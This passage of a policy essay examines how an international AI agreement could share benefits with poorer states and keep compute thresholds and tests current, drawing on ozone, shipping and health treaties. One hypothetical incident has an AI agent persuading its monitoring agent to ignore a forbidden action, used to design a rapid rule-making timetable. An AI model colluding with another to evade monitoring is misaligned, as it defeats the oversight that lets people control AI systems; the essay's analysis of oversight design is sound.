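The Montreal Protocol offered developing countries extra time to comply as well as money. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. In the end, industrial countries stopped producing and using CFCs by 1996, with small exceptions, and developing countries had until 2010.

The Multilateral Fund began in 1991 with $160 million for three years and the prospect of another $80 million once large countries such as China and India joined. It pays only the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory must replace equipment to stop using CFCs, the fund pays for the conversion but not for expanding the factory. Seven developing and seven industrial countries sit on its executive committee, and a contested decision needs a majority of each group. Donors have provided more than $4 billion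 since 1991, well over 90% of what they pledged, and former Soviet states account for much of the shortfall.

The protocol also protects recipients when promised support does not arrive. A developing country can notify the other parties that it cannot comply because it has not received the money or technology. While they consider what to do, they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it. An AI agreement could copy this clause. Poorer states would have reason to insist on it, since only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target in 2023, as Dennis and colleagues point out.

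In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC production over about a decade. It paid in instalments and checked production each year. Both countries closed their plants ahead of the 2010 deadline, apart from small amounts for medical inhalers.

A fund that pays states in instalments for complying with an AI agreement can deter cheating by withholding later payments, which it could not do if it had paid everything in advance. Suppose that complying costs a state $20 million a year, and that the fund pays it $25 million at the end of each year in which it complies. A state that cheats for a year saves $20 million. If the fund catches it and withholds only that year's payment, the state loses $25 million, so it gains on average from cheating unless the chance of being caught is above 80%. If the fund also expels it for the next five years, the state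 loses another $5 million a year in net gains, which brings its total loss to $50 million. It then loses on average from cheating if the chance of being caught is above 40%.

The ozone fund's leverage did not last. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and a study the next year traced much of the increase to eastern China. The payments for closing CFC plants had ended by then, although China was still receiving money to phase out other chemicals. Air monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had detected the emissions, which fell sharply after the discovery.

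The fund probably did more for compliance than nuclear technical cooperation did, because it paid for what the treaty required. But its success also depended on affordable substitutes and on the bans on trade with non-parties.

The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay for developing countries would work badly for AI. A country that kept using CFCs for another decade made a slow problem slightly worse, but a single dangerous model could cause harm within weeks. A grace period would be safer for administrative duties, such as setting up a regulator, than for testing models above the compute threshold. Few poorer states would be affected by having to test such models from the start, since most have none.

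### Virus samples for vaccines

Flu vaccines depend on countries sending virus samples to laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). By early 2007 Indonesia, then badly affected by bird flu, had stopped sending samples, objecting that foreign companies were using its viruses to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The 2009 flu pandemic supported this complaint, as rich countries bought most of the early vaccine. WHO eventually delivered 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, mostly after the worst had passed.

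WHO's members agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Countries are expected to share virus samples promptly. A vaccine maker that receives them signs a contract with WHO, in which it may, for instance, promise to donate at least 10% of its output in a pandemic or to reserve 10% at affordable prices. Companies also pay $28 million a year, half the running costs of the laboratory network, and had paid more than $200 million by the early 2020s. There has been no flu pandemic since the agreement, so it is not yet known whether companies will deliver the promised vaccine or whether governments will allow it to be exported.

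Most countries kept sharing samples, but in 2018 *The New York Times* reported that China had withheld samples of a dangerous flu strain from American laboratories for more than a year. The framework is not a treaty, and WHO distributes the benefits according to need, so a country that withholds samples does not lose its share of vaccine. The contracts also cover only physical samples, so a company can avoid them by working from a published genetic sequence, much as a developer can copy a model's abilities without obtaining its chips.

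An attempt to extend the bargain to other diseases has been slower. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left the detailed rules to an annex. The target is for participating companies to provide WHO with 20% of their production, at least half of it as donations. CIVICUS Lens' *Pandemic Agreement* explained at the time that the treaty could not open for ratification until the annex was ready, and would then need 60 ratifications. It described a familiar split between southern states seeking affordable medicines and northern states protecting their pharmaceutical companies. Many of the commitments are binding in form but "softer and aspirational" in content, according to ASIL Insights (2025).

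The flu framework worked as well as it did because Indonesia had something the companies needed. Sastry, Heim and colleagues note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that one can argue for sharing AI's benefits because everyone bears some of its risk, but that many international agreements are better understood as deals. States without frontier developers have less to offer than Indonesia did. They can check for smuggled chips at customs, report AI incidents, and refuse to host developers who want to escape the rules. That refusal is worth most from a country with cheap electricity and plenty of land, and very little from one where nobody would build a large data centre anyway. An agreement based purely on deals would therefore leave the poorest states with almost nothing.

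### A share in a joint laboratory

Some proposals would let states build advanced AI together. People often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 and pay for roughly in proportion to national income.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a treaty to create a joint AI laboratory and a way to distribute its benefits among member states. Countries that would otherwise have no part in developing the technology could then influence it. In a separate policy paper, Miotti and Akash Wasil propose that only this laboratory should train models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty sets the equivalent threshold for its own joint laboratory at 10²³ FLOP.

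Other versions are more modest or less inclusive. The Frontier AI Collaborative described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) could buy existing systems as well as develop new ones, then adapt and distribute them to people the market underserves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) considers a partnership between companies and governments led by the United States and its allies, which would leave out most of the developing world.

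Scholefield and colleagues regard trade and benefit sharing as more promising incentives than joint research. They do not give a reason, but the terms of their treaty may explain why. A joint laboratory would be most attractive to states without their own developers if it alone were allowed to build the best models, and the treaty gives no laboratory that exemption. Without it, members would be paying for a competitor to Google and OpenAI that might well fall behind.

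Large joint projects also tend to be slow. Seven partners, including the United States, China and the EU, signed the agreement for the ITER fusion reactor in 2006 and hoped to switch it on in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034.

Secrecy is an even harder problem. Hausenloy and colleagues want broad international representation, but they accept that the danger of misuse may require security checks and a more selective membership. In the 1970s, the engineer A. Q. Khan learned about uranium centrifuges while working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took the designs home to Pakistan. Members can exclude a state from joint research, as CERN did when it ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, but that state's scientists keep the knowledge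 they have already gained.

A laboratory that worked only on safety would avoid much of this. It could also bring skilled people to the bodies that oversee an agreement, which Wasil and others have claimed is an advantage of joint research in general. But countries that had not joined would also benefit from its results, so it would give states less reason to sign.

### What China, the United States and the UN offer now

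China has made the most visible offer. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37, including Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). China was the first country to approve it. By November, 38 countries had joined, but the organisation was not yet fully operating (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)).

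Any state can join WAICO. Its priorities are training and joint research, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). That is about seven places a year for each of the 134 countries in the Group of 77.

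WAICO's stated aims include safe and trustworthy AI, but the published descriptions do not mention any requirement for members to test models or accept inspections. If membership carries a condition, it is a less direct one concerning technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising these standards among the organisation's main functions, and SESEC leaves open whether members will in practice adopt standards led by China. At the launch, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Some members also have limited alternatives. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, Russia or Venezuela, all of which now belong to WAICO.

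The United States mostly offers to sell other states its AI. An executive order of July 2025 created a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications, with help from government loans and guarantees. Earlier efforts were small. Dennis and colleagues report that the US export credit agency approved nearly $8 million for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023. The State Department's 2024 partnership on inclusive AI promised $100 million. The new packages must comply with American export controls and rules on end users. When the Commerce Department approved large chip sales to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in November 2025, it required security measures and reporting. These conditions are meant to keep the technology away from China and other adversaries, and do not require the buyer's government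 to adopt a safety rule.

The UN's offer comes with the fewest conditions and the least money. In February 2026 Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. Contributions from governments and companies would be voluntary. If they met the target, the fund would approach the total that the ozone fund has received in more than three decades.

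None of these offers rewards a country for accepting limits on dangerous AI, and together they make such a reward harder to design. A government that can get training from Shanghai and data centres from American companies will not accept inspections in exchange for a slightly better version of either. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the United States could use money or monitored access to its best models to secure international agreements. This could work while those models are clearly better than anything available without conditions. It would work better if the United States and China attached the same safety conditions to their offers, but they are now competing for the same customers.

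### Does sharing spread the danger?

The most serious objection to benefit sharing is that it could give more people dangerous abilities. A model that helps a clinic in Nairobi interpret test results might also help someone there, or someone who has stolen a clinic's password, make a pathogen. Sharing could also create new competitors. If chips and know-how bring a lagging state closer to the leaders, it may join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of, and all developers may then take fewer safety precautions.

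Dennis and colleagues take both risks seriously and accept that the harm could outweigh the benefits, but they argue that access can be supervised. Under "structured access", a developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through a controlled connection. The developer can refuse dangerous requests, limit how far users modify the model, and close accounts. Similarly, a cloud provider can examine how a customer uses its computing power to check that nobody is training a high-risk model on capacity meant for a university.

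Supervised access to a model works well for ordinary uses and, unlike releasing the model for download, lets the developer correct mistakes. But users can bypass safeguards, and a patient user can collect enough answers to train a copy. Supervision could also let a foreign company see what the recipient's hospitals and ministries are asking, so a government might reasonably prefer a weaker model that it controls. An independent body or the recipient's own regulator could hold the records and investigate suspicious use, but the developer would have to trust that body.

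Some offers also carry much less risk than others. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and with applications for problems such as disease and poor harvests. Some sharing also makes the giver safer. Software that finds weaknesses in a power company's network or detects an outbreak early can stop harm before it crosses a border, though attackers can also use tools that find weaknesses. The United States already shares satellite tracking data with China to prevent collisions in space, despite their rivalry.

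Such offers may satisfy many poorer states, but they will disappoint governments that want to build powerful models of their own. India and the United Arab Emirates, for example, have the money and ambition to ask for large amounts of computing power, and promises from such states not to shelter an unregulated developer would be the most valuable. They would find computing power in their own countries more attractive than supervised access to somebody else's model. It could be offered on the condition that they report large training runs and submit the resulting models to the same tests as American and Chinese ones.

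## How can an agreement keep up with AI that changes within months?

Most of the proposed agreements apply only to models above a compute threshold. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, so a threshold that covers every dangerous model when governments sign could miss many two years later. Tests also go out of date as models master the tasks and develop abilities that nobody thought to test for.

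### How fast a compute threshold drifts

Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP of training before it can break into a well-defended network, and governments set the threshold for audits there. If the computation needed for that ability halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth of the threshold, or 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in two years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model that no auditor would have the right to examine.

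The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) re-examines. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a newer best guess that the computation needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Halving time | FLOP needed after two years, starting from 10²⁵ |
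|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 12 months | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.8× (Ho and colleagues) | 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁴ |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.6 months | 10²³ |
| 50× (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 2.1 months | 4 × 10²¹ |

At the best guess, the dangerous model needs only 1% of the threshold after two years, so inspectors would have to find much smaller training runs. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 10²¹ operations in a month. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore occupies 10,000 chips for a month, which is difficult to hide, while a run of 10²³ FLOP needs only 100 chips, which would fit in a few racks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of computing power under monitoring would have to grow over time or be large from the start.

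All of these rates are uncertain. Epoch AI found published estimates from about 1.1× to 300× a year, which mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a high estimate of about 60×, but it measures how fast the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. Matching a capability can be much easier than reaching it first. In an early case of distillation that Epoch AI describes, a copy kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the computation. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a treaty, because halting a model does not improve safety if another developer can rebuild it with little computation.

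Other evidence suggests that the drift is slower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help large training runs much more than small ones. If that is right, a developer far below the threshold benefits less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. But the paper extrapolates this result across about five orders of magnitude from experiments with tiny models.

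A limit on computation might do little to slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to train their models and estimated how much computation each took to develop. By its estimates, half could have been developed on just eight H100 GPUs.

The pace of AI progress can also change without warning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that since early 2026 OpenAI's models have been getting better at predicting unseen text about seven times faster than in the previous four years. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) offers the less alarming explanation that OpenAI had struggled to scale up training for two years and the delayed gains then arrived together. Either way, a treaty whose threshold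 fell at the 2022–25 pace might have seemed well designed until this spring and then lagged behind.

### What the threshold doesn't count

Scholefield and colleagues report that the compute thresholds proposed for treaties range from 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10²⁵ (PauseAI), with Bilge at 10²³ and Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, that whole range is equivalent to four years of progress. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

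The 10²⁶ FLOP line misses some frontier models. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident because they relied on the 10²⁶ line (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

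A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the word "most" allows for the strongest models having used more. But a threshold that catches only the largest models is still a poor guide to danger.

Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objects that this is about a hundred times below the leading models and would burden small firms with costs that large ones can absorb, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's proposal covers large developers, which partly answers his objection. But the objection gets stronger as the threshold is lowered, and at 10²¹ FLOPs the rules would apply to anyone who can run one good chip for a month.

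Computation spent after the main training run also weakens thresholds. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

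Drafters disagree about whether to count training done after pretraining. If a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers pretraining alone, a developer can use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for reinforcement learning, and remain exempt despite a total of 1.6 × 10²⁵. Counting all training would close that gap, but it would still omit the computation used when users let a finished model reason for longer or make a hundred attempts at a problem, which can raise its abilities without further training.

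The capability limits that OpenAI has proposed would rest partly on perplexity, or pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Such a limit would not become outdated as algorithms improve, because loss measures the result of pretraining rather than the effort put into it. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137, so a limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

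Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers aren't paying for low loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree that developers could game the measure but would still accept it as one part of a wider scheme. Kaplan's alternative combines loss with tests of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI research AI is doing.

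All this suggests using computation only to decide which models to examine, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty does, and using the test results to decide what happens next. The tests will also need revising, and international law has several ways to revise them without negotiating a new treaty.

### Three ways to change the rules

**Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol.** The parties to the ozone treaty can tighten the timetable for cutting any chemical already on its list. A government submits its proposal at least six months before a meeting. The parties try to reach consensus and, if they fail, can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries present and a majority of the others. Six months after formal notification, the adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, without ratification by national parliaments.

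In September 2007 the parties used this power to bring forward the end of HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced CFCs in many uses. The phase-out deadline moved from 2030 to 2020 for industrial countries and from 2040 to 2030 for developing countries, with small allowances for servicing old equipment. The change took effect in May 2008, about 14 months after the deadline for proposals. The parties have always made adjustments by consensus, but a government that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to agree.

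Adding a new chemical takes an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. An AI agreement with the same design could quickly lower a threshold or a pass mark for computer attacks, but would need an amendment to cover a danger missing from its original list. A broad original list would therefore help, even if some of its entries have no test yet.

**Tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization.** The IMO, the UN agency for shipping, began treating governments' silence as consent to amendments after an earlier procedure failed. Under its 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only when two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. None of the amendments that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that number. Few governments opposed them, but most didn't get round to the paperwork.

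The 1974 convention reversed the default by treating governments that don't object as having accepted. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt a technical amendment, which then takes effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of all parties or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A state that objects is not bound. Governments normally have two years to object and never less than one, and the amendment takes effect six months after that period ends, so in practice the process takes at least 18 months.

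After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments wanted ships and ports to have security plans and trained security officers. They adopted the code in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004. Ordinary amendments take longer, partly because the IMO has grouped many of them into a four-year cycle to spare shipbuilders constant changes. AI developers would welcome similar stability, but ChatGPT had existed for less than four years when many of the treaty proposals appeared.

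**A protocol under a framework convention** is the slowest of the three because states must negotiate and ratify it much as they would a new treaty. The parties to the UN climate convention never agreed on voting rules, so they adopt protocols by consensus, and each protocol binds only the states that ratify it. States negotiated the Kyoto Protocol from 1995 to 1997, but it took effect only in February 2005, after enough industrial countries had ratified it to account for 55% of that group's 1990 emissions.

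The Kyoto Protocol's later revision went worse. In 2012 the parties agreed on new emission targets for 2013 to 2020, but the amendment did not take effect until 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. Governments had promised to act on the targets in the meantime, and many did, but they had no legal duty to do so.

| Route | Who must agree | Who is bound | Time | How far a threshold would drift meanwhile, at 10× a year |
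|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of both groups | All parties | About 14 months | 15-fold |
| IMO tacit acceptance | Two-thirds to adopt, then too few objections to block | All parties except those that object | At least 18 months from adoption | 32-fold |
| Protocol or its amendment | Consensus in the climate case, then ratification | Those that ratify | Two to ten years | At least 100-fold |

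Even the best of these is too slow to keep a compute threshold current. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet at least once a year to review theirs, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think revisions may be necessary every couple of months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a threshold is ten times too high after a year and about 1.5 times too high after two months. Revisions every couple of months would keep up with the technology, but no assembly of governments could work that fast.

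The parties could instead agree on the cuts in advance. A treaty might lower its threshold by a factor of ten every January unless the parties vote to keep it where it is. The stricter rule would then take effect by default, as it does at the IMO. But after four cuts, a threshold that started at 10²⁵ would reach 10²¹ and be useless for choosing which models deserve attention. Governments should treat that point as the deadline for developing better tests, and write the deadline into the agreement.

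### Who should hold the power to revise?

National governments have usually delegated the choice of the number. The EU's AI Act gives it to the Commission's AI Office, according to Scholefield and colleagues, and President Biden's 2023 executive order gave it to the commerce secretary. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would give it to the AI safety institutes.

The institutes are the obvious choice to make technical changes, because they run the tests and are the first to notice when one stops working. If developers have trained their models on a set of practice networks, an institute should be able to replace the networks within a week, without a diplomatic conference. But a government would be rash to let the institutes decide how much danger its population must accept, because some of them depend on developers for access, China has had no official one, and most countries have none.

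Independent scientists have fewer conflicts of this kind, and they can say whether the evidence still supports a rule. But they have no mandate to weigh a small risk of catastrophe against lost medical research or national income, and if they gained that power, they would soon face the political pressure that slows the IPCC.

A workable division would give each group the decisions it is competent to make. Governments would write the acceptable level of risk into the treaty, and only they could change it. The treaty would also set lower and upper limits for the compute threshold, say 10²³ and 10²⁶. The institutes could move the threshold within those limits and change test procedures on their own authority, but would have to publish their reasons. Scientists would report regularly on whether the tests still measured the danger, and any government could use a critical report to demand a vote.

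The maritime voting formula would have odd results if drafters copied it for that last step. No country has close to half of the world's merchant ships under its flag, but the UN panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If states with half of the world's AI computing power could block a change, the United States could do it alone and China could not. Montreal's double majority would work better. A change would need a majority of the states that have frontier developers and a majority of the rest. If the first group contained only the United States and China, both would have to agree, so each would have a veto, which they would probably insist on anyway.

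### From an incident to a new rule

Incidents often reveal what a standard has missed. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not list that family of chemicals. The parties agreed in November 2019 to add it to the strictest schedule, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The delay was tolerable because few states could make the chemical. But by Epoch AI's best guess, the computation needed to reproduce a dangerous AI model would fall by a factor of almost 180 in the same time.

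An AI agreement could set the timetable before anything happens. Suppose an AI agent in a developer's laboratory persuades the agent monitoring it to ignore a forbidden action. Both had passed the required tests because those tests examined each agent alone.

1. **Within three days**, the developer reports the incident to its national institute, which alerts the treaty's secretariat and the other institutes. The US-China incident channel could carry such an alert once the two governments define an incident.
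2. **By day 30**, a standing group of scientists publishes a rapid assessment, much like the UN panel's thematic briefs. It must answer three narrow questions: what happened, whether other models could do the same, and whether the existing tests would have caught it.
3. **By day 45**, if the tests would have missed it, the institutes issue an interim standard, here a test of the two agents together. Developers must apply it at once to any new model above the threshold.
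4. **By day 90**, governments may object. If too few do, the interim standard stands for a year and then lapses unless the parties adopt it permanently.
5. **By day 150**, every state must show that its developers have run the new test on models already in use, or suspend those that have not.

The threshold would drift by a manageable factor of about 2.6 over those five months. The timetable is ambitious but not absurd. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, Europe the day after and the United States on the third day, all under national law. Regulators then took 20 months or more to decide what Boeing had to change. An AI agreement could similarly leave the emergency halt to each state and set the lasting rule through the agreement's own procedure.

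The first step is the weakest, because a developer that expects a report to bring new rules has a reason to call the event a minor fault, and so does its government. The treaty could protect those who report promptly from penalties for the incident itself and punish concealment heavily. It would also need a trigger that doesn't depend on the developer, such as a request from any two institutes or from the victim of an attack. But if the trigger is too sensitive, the scientists will spend their time on trivial failures, and states will learn to ignore the alerts.

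A single accident can also lead to a bad rule. Thirty days is enough to find out how an agent got past its monitor, but probably not how common the weakness is, and officials will be under pressure to ban whatever was in the news. This is the main reason to let the interim standard expire.

### Speed against consent

A quick procedure saves time by binding governments to rules they have not individually approved, and some will refuse. Amendments to the World Health Organization's health regulations also bind governments that do not object in time. In July 2025 the United States formally rejected a set of amendments, citing its sovereignty, two months before they took effect for most other countries. Powerful states can also fight a rule before the period for objections begins. In October 2025, IMO members were due to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions that they had provisionally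 approved in April. The United States threatened countries that supported the charge with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

A state that loses a vote can also leave the agreement. In the ten-state example with trade measures, a member's payoff is 7.5 if all ten states take part and 6.75 if it leaves, a difference of 0.75. A revision that lowers its payoff inside the agreement by 0.5 would still leave it slightly better off staying, but a reduction of 1 would make it leave. That margin limits how much a majority can impose, and larger trade penalties or shared benefits would widen it.

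If either the United States or China left, the agreement might collapse, so other members would rarely dare to outvote them. In practice, fast revision would therefore depend on both governments finding most changes too small to fight over. This favors frequent, modest revisions within limits that both have already accepted. A hundredfold cut to a threshold after two years of neglect would give either government an obvious moment to leave, while lowering the threshold a little every two months would not.

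The agreement could give the minority some protection without slowing updates much. A state that cannot opt out of a test for the most dangerous abilities could still ask scientists to review the interim standard while continuing to apply it. The agreement could also require long notice for withdrawal. The Montreal Protocol requires a year, during which the departing state remains bound and the others can negotiate. But a year is a long time in frontier AI, and a government that had decided to race would probably start preparing the day it gave notice.
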